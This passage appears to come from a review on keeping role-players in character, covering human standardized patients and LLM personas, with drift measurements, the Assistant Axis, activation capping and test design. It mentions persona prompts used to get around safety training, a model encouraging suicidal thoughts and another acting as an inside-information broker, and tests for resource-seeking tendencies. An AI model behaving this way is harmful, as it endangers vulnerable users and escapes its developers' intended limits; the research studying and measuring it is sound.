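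Ding and colleagues compared 23 models on one long session, using the five probes about coding. Averaged over twelve points in the session, the gaps ranged from −0.15 to +0.83. One more model had a gap of +1.00, but they tested it at only one point. In all, 17 of the 23 had a gap of at least 0.30.

| Model | Score after filler | Score after real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
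| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | +0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

A gap near zero can mean either that a model kept the role or that it was barely in the role even after the filler. Llama kept disclaiming preferences after the real session, while Opus expressed them freely in both conditions. The probes can also miss large changes. When the researchers asked Opus for a single computer command with no introduction, its replies were typically about eight times as long after the real session as after the filler, and it broke the required format more often.

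The filler was as long as the real text but left most models closer to the assistant character, so length alone can't explain the gaps. Shuffled sessions and sessions on unrelated work had about the same effect as the real one, so something about real work with an assistant seems to matter, whatever the particular history. The models may have been imitating the replies in the transcript, but most of the 23 models were reading replies that Claude had written. How far each model would drift in a session of its own remains untested.

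The gap usually appeared early and then stayed about the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of +0.68 after one step of work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost none after five steps and +0.68 by step 25. When a session's text gets too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary, but this barely changed the gap, with an average change of −0.03 across 169 such events. This looks more like a quick change of tone than the slow forgetting that "drift" suggests.

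The size of the effect across all 57 sessions is much less certain. The researchers mainly tested Claude Sonnet 5 and found an average gap of +0.17 with their usual judge. With five different judges, the average ranged from −0.12 to +0.17, and the combined average was +0.04, about 1 percent of the scale. But the judges' scores consistently showed more drift in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the size of any single gap.

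Small samples also caused problems. In one check, DeepSeek V3 had a gap of −1.00, but that check used five probes per condition and a provider that sometimes returned empty answers. With 125 answers per condition and a different provider, the gap was +0.44.

In September 2026, Ding and colleagues added newer models. The gap was +1.20 for Claude Opus 5, +0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and +0.01 for GPT-6. Whether a large gap is a fault depends on what the developer wants. The scoring treats an assistant that names a favorite language as having lost its role, but another developer might be happy for it to have opinions. Drift was small on questions about what the model is, such as "Are you a person?", where the average gap among six models that drifted was 0.09.

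### Finding the assistant inside the model

Probes score what a model writes. Lu and colleagues also looked at activations, the numbers a model computes internally while writing, in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers first had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, using five prompts for each role and the same 240 questions. An LLM judge picked out the answers in which the model had taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations for those answers. They did the same for answers the model gave as its ordinary self. The Assistant Axis is the assistant's average minus the average of all the roles. If the assistant's average were (5, 2) and the roles' average were (1, 2), the axis would be (4, 0). Real models have thousands of these numbers, but the calculation is the same. The researchers can then place any reply on the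 axis and see how close it is to the assistant's end.

To see what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end during coding and writing help. They moved away from it when users talked about emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed them about AI consciousness. This may help explain why Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed in the coding session but ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts in the emotional conversation described earlier.

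The content of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. So a model's position seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before, although the latest message itself reflects the earlier conversation. Models can also return to the assistant role after leaving it. One prompt led Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, but after the user had asked enough ordinary how-to questions, Qwen returned to the assistant's range and refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

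Lu and colleagues then built a correction called activation capping. They set a minimum position on the axis. If a reply falls below it, the software adds just enough of the assistant direction to bring it back up to the minimum:

new activations = old activations + (minimum − position) × axis

If the minimum is 5 and the model is at 3, the software adds 2. If the model is at 6, nothing changes. The software applies this rule in several of the model's layers at once, at every word.

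In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent on prompts that use a persona to get around a model's safety training. Scores didn't fall on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the uncapped models had given harmful replies to 65 to 88 percent of these prompts, so many of the prompts would still work. The researchers also chose the settings using the same kinds of tests, so capping would probably do a little worse on other tests. And the method requires access to a model's activations, which companies that sell the use of their models don't usually give customers.

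Another experiment suggests that a model's position on the axis can change without a matching change in its visible behavior. Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back toward the assistant end of the axis after a coding session. Its activations moved as intended, but its answers to the probes didn't become more assistant-like. However, Ding and colleagues pushed at only one layer, and Lu and colleagues had found that capping needs several.

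Capping would be the wrong tool for a model-played patient because it holds the model close to the character it is supposed to leave behind. Pushing models away from that character makes them take on roles more fully, but a strong push also makes some of them mystical and theatrical, which would not help a student practice taking a history of chest pain.

### Reminding the model of its role

A reminder is simpler and works with any model. Leins and colleagues gave the student messages that lasted for one reply and were hidden from the friend. Repeating the whole role description slowed the later decline in symptoms by 35 to 38 percent, and a two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22 to 27 percent.

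Even with the full description repeated three times, the average score fell from 26.3 to 13.2 by the end, so the student still lost half of the symptoms. One reason is that the reminders came late. Without reminders, the score drops by about 20 points over the conversation, and roughly 8 of those points are lost before the first reminder could have an effect. Scores tended to hold steady in the four turns after a reminder and fall again in the next four. Reminding the model from the beginning and more often might therefore work better. In a small follow-up with five reminders instead of three, scores declined slightly less.

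Specific corrections worked much better. Another model compared the student's current symptoms with those in the first four turns and wrote a short instruction about what was missing. This slowed the later decline by 87 percent and left the average at 18.9. But the model writing the instructions was given the same 18 symptoms that the judges were scoring, along with their ratings, so its corrections targeted what was being measured. Other parts of the role might not have improved as much.

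Ding and colleagues had similar success with the assistant character. A short exchange reminding Claude Sonnet 5 that it was an AI without aesthetic preferences raised its average score from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. Several probes ask about preferences, so the reminder practically contains their answers. But even an unrelated exchange about converting units raised the score to 2.00, so any short, orderly interruption would provide part of the benefit.

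Someone running the chest-pain case could repeat the blueprint before every few replies at little cost, with or without fine-tuning.

### When the patient is supposed to change

A real patient doesn't stay the same for the whole interview. He may tire, or come to trust the doctor and admit to something he denied earlier. If the blueprint calls for such a change, a patient who stays the same is out of role. For the chest-pain patient, a developer could write down the expected changes like this:

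| Feature | What the role calls for | What would be drift |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | 6 out of 10 throughout | The pain eases as the conversation becomes friendlier |
| Fear | Eases only if the student explains what will happen next | The patient grows calm without an explanation, or stays just as frightened after one |
| Father's heart attack | Mentioned only if the student asks about the family or parents | The patient brings it up because the student seems kind |
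| Medical knowledge | None | The patient starts using terms that the student hasn't explained |

A measure that compares every answer with the first one can't make these distinctions. It would count a patient who calms down at the right moment as drifting, and one who remains terrified after a good explanation as stable. Luo and Laban acknowledge that they didn't study roles that change during a conversation. The corrections that Leins and colleagues tested have the same weakness. They push the performer back toward the behavior of the first four turns, so the chest-pain patient would become frightened again just after the student had reassured him.

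A better test is to make two copies of the conversation at turn 20 and continue them differently. In one, the student explains that a nurse will take a tracing of the heart and that the doctor will then discuss the result. In the other, the student asks an ordinary question about work. The patient should become calmer only in the first copy, and his pain should be 6 out of 10 in both. If he becomes equally calm in both, his fear has faded regardless of the explanation. The developer should repeat each version several times, since a single calm reply could be chance.

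Tiredness and trust need equally definite rules. "The patient gets tired" does not specify when or how much, whereas a rater can check whether the model follows "after fifteen questions, answer in one short sentence." Trust is harder because it changes the disclosure rules. If the patient is supposed to admit late in the interview that he has been having chest pain for months, the blueprint has to specify what the student must do to earn that admission. Otherwise, nobody reading the transcript can tell whether the patient came to trust the student or the model failed to withhold the information.

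## Change across days, exam seasons and model versions

A performer who stays in role for a whole conversation can still play the role differently next week. An SP may get tired or bored, forget a detail, or pick up a habit from one student and carry it to the next. A language model has none of these problems, but its developer may replace it overnight with a new version. Detecting either kind of change requires comparing performances from different dates, which only works if the scoring has stayed the same.

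### How programs watch for drift

SPs are poor at noticing their own slips. At Manitoba, SPs who rated their own exam performance as good had presented 89 percent of the features correctly, compared with 94 percent for those who rated it fair. Programs therefore rely on other people to notice slips. An examiner who stays in one station all day sees the same SP with every candidate, and in *Stakeholder perspectives on the Emirati board comprehensive clinical examination* one examiner complained that the SP was inconsistent. Trainers also watch live or review recordings. In *Quality assurance methods for performance-based assessments*, Boulet, McKinley and colleagues (2003) recommend comparing SPs' scores with an observer's to catch changes in how SPs score.

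Some programs publish exact rules. In *The social and behavioral influences (SBI) study* (Elias, Shields and colleagues, 2017), SPs with hidden recorders visited doctors who didn't know which patient was the actor. The study tested whether doctors treat cancer pain differently in Black and white patients, so a change in how one SP described the pain could have looked like racial bias. The SPs trained for 50 hours and had to maintain at least 90 percent role fidelity. Trainers listened to each of the first 15 visits within two business days and to every third visit after that, or more often if an SP needed it.

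The plan called for about 180 visits by twelve SPs, an average of 15 each. If the rule applied to each SP separately, trainers would have heard most of the visits. But the fidelity scale also covered nonverbal signs of pain, some of which, such as a grimace, can't be heard in an audio recording.

A 90 percent threshold also treats all mistakes alike. If the chest-pain blueprint had 20 features, an SP could get the father's heart attack wrong every time and still score 95 percent. Abshire, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Actor feedback and rigorous monitoring*, separated major errors from minor ones. Their trial tested whether doctors would tell the daughter of a dying man how sick he was, and three actors played the daughter. Two clinicians reviewed every performance and marked an error as major if it could have changed what the doctor did. "I guess I'm the decision-maker" was a minor error,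 although the daughter wasn't supposed to know such terms. Saying that she didn't understand was a major error, because it invited the doctor to explain the prognosis more clearly.

Most teaching programs check much less. Uzelli Yılmaz, Last and colleagues (2022), in *Quality in Standardized Patient Training and Delivery*, collected six years of feedback forms from a Canadian program with more than 200 SPs and found only 138, fewer than one per SP. On a scale from 1 ("needs to be retrained") to 5 ("excellent"), trainers gave an average of 4.84 for knowledge of the case and 4.86 for appropriate responses, and no SP scored below 4 for responses.

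The written comments were more critical. One SP "gave out case information far too easily," and another showed no shortness of breath until the physical examination. An instructor noticed that an SP's anger seemed to depend on how capable the student was. If raters describe such faults in the comments but still give a 4 or 5, a rule requiring retraining at a score of 1 will almost never apply.

### Whether feedback and retraining work

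Retraining is common. In Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), *A qualitative exploration of quality assurance for standardized patient in China*, staff and SPs from 12 institutions described continuing supervision and periodic retraining but still named inconsistent performance as a major problem. Because the study relied on interviews, it can't show whether the retraining helped.

In a study by Abshire and colleagues, actors gave 116 performances over about a year. After each one, the person running the simulation gave them immediate comments, and they then received a written report showing where each error occurred and what they should have said. They also met as a group for an hour after 9, 32 and 77 performances. The rate of major errors fell by 75 percent after the first meeting and stayed low.

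The meeting may not explain all of the improvement. Only nine performances came before it, about three per actor, and people usually improve fastest when they are new to a task. The researchers estimated the effects of practice and of the meetings in separate models, so they can't separate the two effects. They used the meetings to announce additions to the script, so some errors may have disappeared because the actors now had an official answer to a question they had been answering by improvising.

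For programs with less money, Abshire and colleagues suggest a group meeting once most actors have performed at least ten times, plus individual feedback on a random 10 percent of performances. They didn't test this version. Their own first meeting came much earlier, and they reviewed every performance.

A 10 percent sample is enough to find a fault that an SP repeats every time, but it is much less likely to catch an occasional one. Suppose an SP performs 40 times and makes a major error in one performance out of ten. A reviewer who watches four performances has about a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴) of seeing no major error.

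If feedback doesn't help, the program can replace the SP. Tamblyn suggests that people who need more than two training sessions might be best left out, though the Manitoba data can't show that they would have done badly in an easier role. In Alberta, SPs playing the same case differed more from each other than from their own earlier performances, so replacing an SP in the middle of an exam could introduce a bigger change than the drift it was meant to fix.

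### Fatigue and forgetting

Some SPs at Manitoba saw as many as ten students a day. Their overall accuracy stayed at about 93 to 94 percent, mainly because most of the features were facts from the patient's history. Their accuracy on physical findings fell from 88 percent in the first three encounters of the day to 76 percent in the next three and 73 percent after that.

SPs, by contrast, portrayed emotion least accurately at the start of the day, at 87 percent. Accuracy improved in the fourth to sixth encounters and then declined slightly. Tamblyn attributes the low start to some SPs needing time to get into the role. Barrows recommended a practice encounter with the trainer before the first student arrives, which would give them that time.

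Accuracy in portraying emotion also fell with time since training, from 93 percent in the first week to 86 percent in the second. Accuracy on history and physical findings showed no such decline. Tamblyn proposes a weekly review of emotion for roles that require it.

These are reasonable precautions, but the evidence behind them is weak. The number of earlier encounters explained only about 2 percent of the variation in accuracy on physical findings and 3 percent on emotion. Few cases included either, so one difficult case or one tired SP could have produced much of the pattern.

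The Alberta exam found no major change over the day, but with only six filmed encounters per SP, it could easily have missed a modest decline. The studies may also disagree because their roles made different demands. Holding a leg as if paralyzed takes physical effort all day, while remembering that the patient smokes takes almost none. Emotional roles can be tiring too. Yauger and colleagues describe a study in which SPs played relatives of a child with delayed speech, and fatigue from the emotional work made their performances less reliable.

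Erby, Roter and Biesecker (2011), in *Examination of standardized patient performance*, looked more closely at the parts of a performance that a script doesn't fix. They randomly assigned 177 genetic counselors to six SPs, about 30 to each. They used videos and transcripts to assess the SPs' general communication style and emotional manner, as well as their factual accuracy. The SPs presented 91 percent of the scripted items accurately in a prenatal case and 89 percent in a cancer case.

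Performances were generally consistent over time, although some small changes were statistically significant. The SPs differed from each other in accuracy, communication style and some aspects of emotion. Counselors were randomly assigned to SPs, so these differences are unlikely to come from the counselors. All six SPs seemed about equally realistic, so a trainer who checked only for realism would have missed the differences. Erby and colleagues conclude that training should do more to make SPs consistent with one another.

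Fatigue could also affect how SPs score students. *The Accuracy of Standardized Patients' Rating according to the Order of Examinees* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2007) compared the checklists of 16 SPs in Seoul with answer keys made from video. Each SP scored 16 students in a row. They got an average of 3.8 items wrong, and made no more errors with the last students than with the first. The researchers didn't check whether the SPs' acting got worse.

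A tired SP seems more likely to stop showing the limp or the fear than to get the facts wrong. A program that can review only a few recordings should therefore choose some from late in the day and check the SP's facial expressions and body language.

### Five years of the Swiss exam

The largest of these studies, by Schnabel and colleagues, covers five Swiss licensing exams from 2016 to 2021, with none in 2020 because of the pandemic. In those exams, 37 SP educators observed 1,803 encounters. More than 5,000 candidates each went through 12 stations, almost all with SPs, so the educators saw roughly 3 percent of the encounters.

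Observers used the FAIR OSCE form, which has 20 items on how the standardized patient (SP) introduces the role, delivers information and portrays the patient, among other things. For each item, the observer chooses "do not agree" (−1), "agree" (+1), "completely agree" (+2) or "not applicable." The items don't depend on the case, so the exam can use the same form every year even when the patients change. However, a score doesn't show which fact the SP got wrong.

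The average rating rose over the years, and no item received "do not agree" in more than 5 percent of observations. The rise was statistically significant but small. Differences between years accounted for 2 percent of the variation in ratings (eta squared = 0.02). With so many observations, even a slight change can be statistically significant.

It's also unclear whether the SPs changed or the raters did. Most of the raters were local trainers judging SPs whom they or their colleagues had trained. Schnabel and colleagues acknowledge this bias and point out that it would apply to all sites. It could still affect the trend, because mostly the same trainers took part year after year, and they may have become more generous or more attached to their SPs. The number of observations also rose from 168 in 2016 to 499 in 2021, which may have changed the mix of stations.

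The study doesn't report how well two raters agree when they use the form on the same encounter. Exam staff who keep recordings can check both rater agreement and change over time by having trainers from different sites rate old and new performances in random order, without telling them the year.

### When a case's average score moves

Watching performances takes time, so examining bodies also look for drift in the scores they already have. They can store the average score for each combination of case and SP, then compare it with the average for later groups of students.

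Suppose students have averaged 70 percent on the chest-pain case with a certain SP, and this year's students average 76 percent. They also score 2 points higher than earlier groups on the other cases, so they are probably a little better in general. The remaining 4 points are unexplained, and if the exam doesn't correct for them, students who get this case will have an advantage over those who get a different one.

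The scores alone can't show where the 4 points came from. The SP may have started to mention the father without being asked. The students may have had a new course on chest pain, or someone may have posted the case online. The person scoring the students may also have become more lenient. Each explanation calls for a different check:

| Possible cause | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The SP plays the case differently | Compare old and new recordings with the blueprint, in random order |
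| The students know more about this topic | Look at their scores on written questions or other cases about the same topic |
| The case has leaked | See whether scores rise from the first day of the exam to the last, and whether students ask about unusual details very early |
| The scoring has changed | Have the current raters score old recordings again |

Correcting for better students can also hide leaked cases. If half of the cases have leaked, this year's students will look stronger on all of those cases, and the examining body may conclude that the group is unusually good.

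Homer (2024), in *Do stations get easier over time?*, looked for signs that content had leaked from the British exam for doctors who trained abroad. The analysis covers more than 18,000 results from over 750 stations between 2016 and 2023. After allowing for the station, the examiner and the date, Homer found that candidates' average results at a station rose by about 11 percent for every 100 times the exam used it.

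Homer concludes that leaks probably have little effect. This is fair for the average station, which appears about 24 times in the data. That many uses would correspond to a rise of less than 3 percent. The conclusion is less reassuring for a station used 100 times, and Homer suggests retiring stations after a set number of uses. The rise may not come from leaks at all, because SPs and examiners also get used to a station.

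Differences between examiners accounted for 21 percent of the variation in results, and differences between stations for 27 percent. So when the average score for a case changes, it makes sense to check who was scoring before concluding that students cheated.

### What can change when a model stays in use

A model doesn't get tired, but a lot can change while it is in use. A general model name may point to a newer version than it did last month. A colleague may add a sentence to the prompt to fix one complaint and inadvertently make the patient more talkative everywhere else. The software around the model may start to shorten long conversations, or the developer may switch to a cheaper judge. Each test result should therefore include the exact version, full prompt and settings of both the model and the judge.

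A newer model version isn't necessarily better at holding a role, as two of the simulated customers in *UserProxyBench* showed. Changing the judge can matter just as much, and in the coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied, it reversed the direction of the average drift.

If the developer replaces the patient model and the judge at the same time, a simple before-and-after comparison can be wrong about the direction of the change. Here is an invented example, with average portrayal accuracy in percent:

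| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Old patient model** | 90 | 95 |
| **New patient model** | 88 | 94 |

The score rose from 90 with the old system to 94 with the new one because the new judge is more lenient. Both judges give the new patient a lower score than the old one.

To fill in the table, the developer needs conversations from both patient models and verdicts from both judges. The old judge has to score the new conversations before its provider withdraws it. If it's already gone, the developer can instead use any saved conversations that people have scored.

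### Rescoring old conversations

Testing organizations have the same problem when they hire new raters or update the software that scores essays. They have the new rater or software rescore old answers, then compare the new scores with the original ones. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that the usual comparison can indicate drift where there is none, depending on how the organization chose the old answers.

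Suppose, for example, that 10 percent of the archived conversations contain a slip. Suppose also that the old and new judges each classify 90 percent of conversations correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. The old judge will have flagged 18 percent of the archive, 9 percent with real slips and 9 percent without.

Slips are rare, so the developer rescores 100 conversations that the old judge flagged and 100 that it accepted. Only half of the flagged conversations contain a slip. The new judge flags 45 of those 50, plus 5 of the 50 that were fine. It also flags about 11 of the 100 accepted conversations. In total it flags 61, compared with the old judge's 100, so it looks far more lenient even though it is exactly as strict. This happens because the developer chose so many flagged conversations that the sample overrepresents the old judge's false alarms.

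Donoghue and Sgammato recommend grouping the answers by original score and comparing each group's new scores with those a second rater gave at the time of the original scoring. In the example, a second judge at that time would also have flagged about 50 of the first 100 conversations and 11 of the others, so the developer would see that nothing had changed. In their simulations, this method detected drift well, while the usual comparison was unreliable.

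The method needs care when the judges are LLMs. If the developer has turned off the randomness, a second run of the old judge will mostly repeat its first verdicts, including the mistakes. The new judge would then seem to have changed just because it makes different mistakes. Rescoring costs much less with a model than with people, so the developer can usually rescore the whole archive or a large random sample. In the example, both judges would flag 18 percent of the archive.

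A new judge can flag the same number of conversations as the old one but disagree about which ones to flag. If it accepts 50 conversations that the old judge flagged and flags 50 that the old judge accepted, the average stays the same. Someone should read a sample of both groups, especially if the disagreements involve one rule. The new judge might, for example, be stricter about medical terms but miss unrequested disclosures.

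### Setting the limits before the update

To check the patient model itself, the developer can keep a frozen set of probes and put them to every new version, each in a fresh conversation and many times over. It's important to choose the limits before seeing the results, because otherwise it's tempting to decide that whatever the new version does is good enough. For the chest-pain patient, the rules might look like this (the limits are only illustrations):

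| What the student says | What it tests | Limit for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| "Does the pain spread anywhere?" | Facts | At least 95 percent of answers mention the left arm |
| "I see, go on." | Disclosure | Mentions the father at most 5 percentage points more often than the old version |
| "It's a sharp pain, isn't it?" | Resistance to suggestion | Agrees in no more than 2 percent of answers |
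| "What do you think is causing it?" | Medical knowledge | Names a diagnosis in no more than 2 percent of answers |

The limits are strictest for mistakes that could change what the student does, as in the trial by Abshire and colleagues. Averaging the results of all four probes would hide a failure on one of them.

The number of conversations matters as much as the limit. Suppose nothing has changed, and both versions mention the father in 10 percent of conversations. With 100 conversations per version, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference is about 8 points in either direction, so the developer couldn't rule out an increase of more than 5 points even if the two versions got identical test results. With 1,000 conversations per version, the margin is about 2.6 points, which is small enough to accept the new version with some confidence. A small test that finds no significant difference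 is therefore weak evidence that the role is stable, for models as well as for SPs.

Single probes can't show how the patient behaves late in an interview. The developer could insert a probe at turn 20 of an archived conversation, but the new version might imitate the old version's replies in the transcript. This method is good for comparing how two versions continue from the same point, but to find out whether the new version stays in role through turn 20 on its own, the developer has to run complete new conversations.

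When a new version fails, the developer can stay with the old one while it's available, or change the prompt and test again. The second test should include all the probes, since an instruction that stops the patient from mentioning his father unprompted may also stop him from answering when the student asks.

Frozen probes can leak, just like exam cases. If a developer keeps adjusting the prompt until the patient passes the same 20 questions, the patient may still handle others badly. Published probes can also end up in the training data of later models. It helps to keep a second set of probes that nobody uses while editing the prompt, and to run it on both versions just before the switch. If the new version does better than the old one on the familiar probes but worse on the reserved ones, the improvement probably comes from tuning the prompt to the test.

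## Testing a performer with a scripted partner

When a real student scores 65 percent on a case, nobody knows for certain whether the score is accurate. One way to check is to use a standardized examinee, a person trained to show a known level of skill who poses to the SPs as an ordinary student. If the examinee should have scored 80 percent but the SP's checklist comes to 65, there is a mistake somewhere. The examinee may have left the script, the SP may have recorded the encounter wrongly, or the checklist may be unclear.

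### Seven doctors posing as students

In *Performance of 'standardized examinees' in a standardized-patient examination of clinical skills*, Pangaro, Worth-Dickstein and colleagues (1997) sent seven internal medicine residents through a trial exam of the National Board of Medical Examiners with twelve 15-minute cases. For six of the cases, the residents had learned which checklist items to carry out and which to leave out. The "strong" examinees were supposed to score 80 percent and the "weak" ones 40 percent. None of the standardized patients noticed that the residents were following a script.

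The SPs scored 40 of these encounters, with 659 checklist items in total. On 84 items, or 13 percent, their record didn't match what the examinee had been trained to do. A mismatch alone doesn't show who made the mistake, so someone has to watch the tape. In the chest-pain case, the item about family history could go wrong in several ways:

| Script | Tape | SP's checklist | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
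| Ask | The examinee asks | Not ticked | The SP missed or forgot it |
| Ask | The examinee doesn't ask | Not ticked | The examinee forgot |
| Don't ask | The examinee doesn't ask | Ticked | The SP gave undeserved credit |
| Don't ask | The examinee asks | Ticked | The examinee did too much |
| Ask | "Is everyone at home well?" | Not ticked | The script or checklist is too vague |

Pangaro and colleagues reviewed the tapes of cases in which agreement fell below 85 percent. They estimated that the examinees had followed their training on 97 percent of the items and that the SPs had been accurate on 91 percent. Examinees therefore made about 20 mistakes and SPs about 60, so the SPs probably caused about three quarters of the mismatches. Most of the discrepancies in the review concerned communication skills, which the SPs at Manitoba also found hardest to agree on.

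Two mistakes can cancel out. If a weak examinee asks about the family by accident and the SP forgets to tick the item, the checklist matches the script and nobody reviews the tape. If the mistakes are independent, with error rates of 3 and 9 percent, this should happen on only about two of the 659 items.

After the corrections, the strong examinees averaged 77.3 percent and the weak ones 44.0 percent. These averages are close enough to the targets to be useful, and the strong examinees outscored the weak ones in all six cases.

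### Confidence and borderline performances

Standardized examinees can also show whether irrelevant factors bias SPs' scoring. Worth-Dickstein, Pangaro and colleagues (2005), in *Use of "standardized examinees" to screen for standardized-patient scoring bias*, trained eight examinees to fail six cases, with four acting confident and four acting insecure. Seven lay reviewers rated the two groups' manner very differently, but the SPs' checklist scores showed no difference.

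With only four people per group, the study could easily have missed a small bias. All eight were supposed to fail, so the result doesn't show whether confidence helps a student who is close to passing. A checklist of things the student did also leaves less room for general impressions than a rating does.

In *Standardized examinees*, Zimmermann and Kadmon (2020) found a possible bias of this kind in examiners' ratings. They trained twelve medical students in Heidelberg to give either an excellent or a borderline performance at a surgical station. Twenty examiners then watched videos from one station. They gave the excellent students an average of 4.80 out of 5 for social competence and the borderline students 4.13, although both groups had the same script for social competence.

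Zimmermann and Kadmon suspect a halo effect, in which a poor impression of the students' medical knowledge lowers the rating of their manner. But the scripts could also tell students to answer hesitantly or only when prompted, and the examiners may have reacted to that. A clearer test would include students who give poor answers fluently.

Borderline students were also harder to play than excellent ones. Examiners tend to repeat the question or offer advice when a student struggles, and this led some of those playing borderline students to give answers they were supposed to withhold. Others exaggerated their hesitation so much that they ran short of time.

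The borderline performance was scripted to earn about 17 of 25 points, the pass mark. Experienced examiners gave these students an average of 15.15 points and inexperienced examiners gave them 13.50, so a student scripted to just pass would typically have failed with either group. The examiners may have been too harsh, or the students may have left out too much. In the live part of the study, the tapes showed some clear errors by examiners. One examiner gave no credit for things the student had said or done, and another credited a student with something the SP had said.

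### Testing a virtual counseling client

A developer can give a model a scripted partner by writing the partner's lines in advance. Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht (2026) did this in *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* with VirCo, a model-played client for German students learning to counsel people online. One of the clients is Lina, who gave up cannabis a week ago and whose husband still smokes it. Each test case contains an earlier conversation and a new message from the counselor, and the model writes the client's next reply.

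| What the case tests | Cases | Examples of the counselor's message |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 65 | Questions about the client's problem or personal details, including some that the role description doesn't answer |
| Coherence | 45 | A question the client has already answered, or "Can you explain that in more detail?" |
| Unexpected input | 54 | "Which is the longest river in the world?", a rude remark, advice to lock up a son until he tells the truth, a very long message, or a question followed by "and true is true" several times |

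The researchers first tested Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023. Three people and an LLM judge, GPT-4, rated its replies. The people found 85 to 95 percent of the replies coherent and 80 to 90 percent fully consistent with the character. (The lowest human figure for coherence is 88 percent in the paper's text but 85 in its table.) GPT-4 rated 70 percent coherent and 66 percent fully consistent. It gave the lowest coherence rating to 50 of the 164 replies, while the three people gave that rating to 4, 4 and 13.

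More than half of GPT-4's lowest ratings were for replies to unexpected input. In most cases, GPT-4 marked down the client for the counselor's behavior, such as an off-topic question or unethical advice. In an earlier test without such input, GPT-4 and the human raters both accepted more than 89 percent of the replies.

Rudolph and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 isn't suitable for judging these exceptional situations, but it might have done better with clearer instructions. The researchers told it to look for a natural flow without abrupt changes of topic, and a counselor who suddenly asks about rivers breaks that flow whatever the client replies.

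The human ratings aren't a very firm standard either. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.46 for coherence and 0.28 for persona. These values may be low partly because most replies got the best rating, but the raters also disagreed about which replies were bad. In each pair of raters, including pairs with GPT-4, both called a reply incoherent in only 3 to 33 percent of the cases where at least one did.

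The raters did all agree that one reply lacked emotion. The counselor had told the client to get out of the chat if the counseling didn't help, and the client answered, "Okay, thanks for the help."

In a second test, people sorted the replies of eight model versions by how well they fitted the client and the conversation. A version of Vicuna came first, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters came last. Storing the parameters of two 8-billion-parameter models at lower precision, which makes them cheaper to run, didn't noticeably hurt their performance. All of these models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so we can infer little about current ones from the ranking. The human ratings also aren't broken down by type of case, so it's unclear how much worse Vicuna did with the river question than with ordinary ones.

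### What a fixed script gains and loses

With a fixed script, every performer gets the same questions, and the developer knows many of the right answers in advance. But the script can't adapt to the performer's replies. Suppose the student is scripted to ask "Does the pain spread anywhere?" and then "How far down your arm does it go?" If the patient wrongly answers no to the first question, the second makes no sense. From then on, the test measures how the patient deals with a confused student. Rudolph and colleagues avoid this by stopping after one reply, so they can't see whether the client recovers from a slip. They suspect that unexpected messages would do more damage over a longer conversation.

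Standardized examinees are more flexible because they know what to do and what to leave out but can still respond to the SP. A developer could give a second model similar instructions. In the chest-pain case, a "strong" student would be told to ask about family illness, and a "weak" one would be told not to. The father's heart attack should then come up in every conversation with the strong student and in none with the weak one. If the patient mentions it to the weak student, that is an unrequested disclosure, and if the LLM judge credits the weak student with asking about it, the judge has made an error.

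The developer has to check that this partner follows its own instructions. The residents' 97 percent is very good, but with about 16 items per encounter, that still means one deviation in every two encounters. The simulated customers in *UserProxyBench* broke their instructions far more often. If the partner asks a forbidden question, the developer should exclude that conversation from the comparison or score it against what the partner actually asked.

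A test can also include a performer with a known fault. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this to check a test of harmful tendencies, such as seeking more resources than a task needs. Two samples from the same model showed no difference, as they should. Kaplan then fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share of harmful advice from none to all.

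Llama 3.1 8B's answers got worse as the share of harmful advice increased. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, seemed unaffected even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, and its answers changed only at 90 percent. When Kaplan turned off its reasoning, its answers changed steadily as the share increased.

Unlike an examinee trained to score 80 percent, a model trained on a certain amount of bad advice has no expected score, so the Qwen results alone could mean either that the test missed a change in the answers or that the answers had not changed. The model's activations and a second run without reasoning were needed to show that the training had affected the model but the reasoning had kept the effect out of the answers.

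A developer testing a role can set the expected result more directly, for example by instructing one copy of the chest-pain patient to mention the father unasked in every conversation. If the developer replaces 10 percent of the ordinary patient's conversations with conversations from this copy, the measured rate of unrequested disclosure should rise by almost 10 percentage points. If it rises by only 4, the test is missing more than half of these disclosures.

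### When doctors recognize the patient

Standardized examinees have to stay undetected, because an SP who recognizes one might score more carefully than usual. Medical researchers face the same problem when they send SPs into clinics unannounced to see how doctors treat ordinary patients.

Detection rates vary widely. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues, 2009) found three reports that gave a rate, each about 3 percent, but all three describe 160 visits to 20 doctors at two clinics, so they seem to come from a single study. In *Family Medicine Residents' Performance with Detected Versus Undetected Simulated Patients* (Kahan, Liu and colleagues, 2004), residents detected the SP on 45 of 104 visits, or 43 percent. These SPs played problem drinkers with high blood pressure or insomnia. Residents said they detected an SP because the SP "did not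 act like a drinker" or came from a different social class than the clinic's usual patients.

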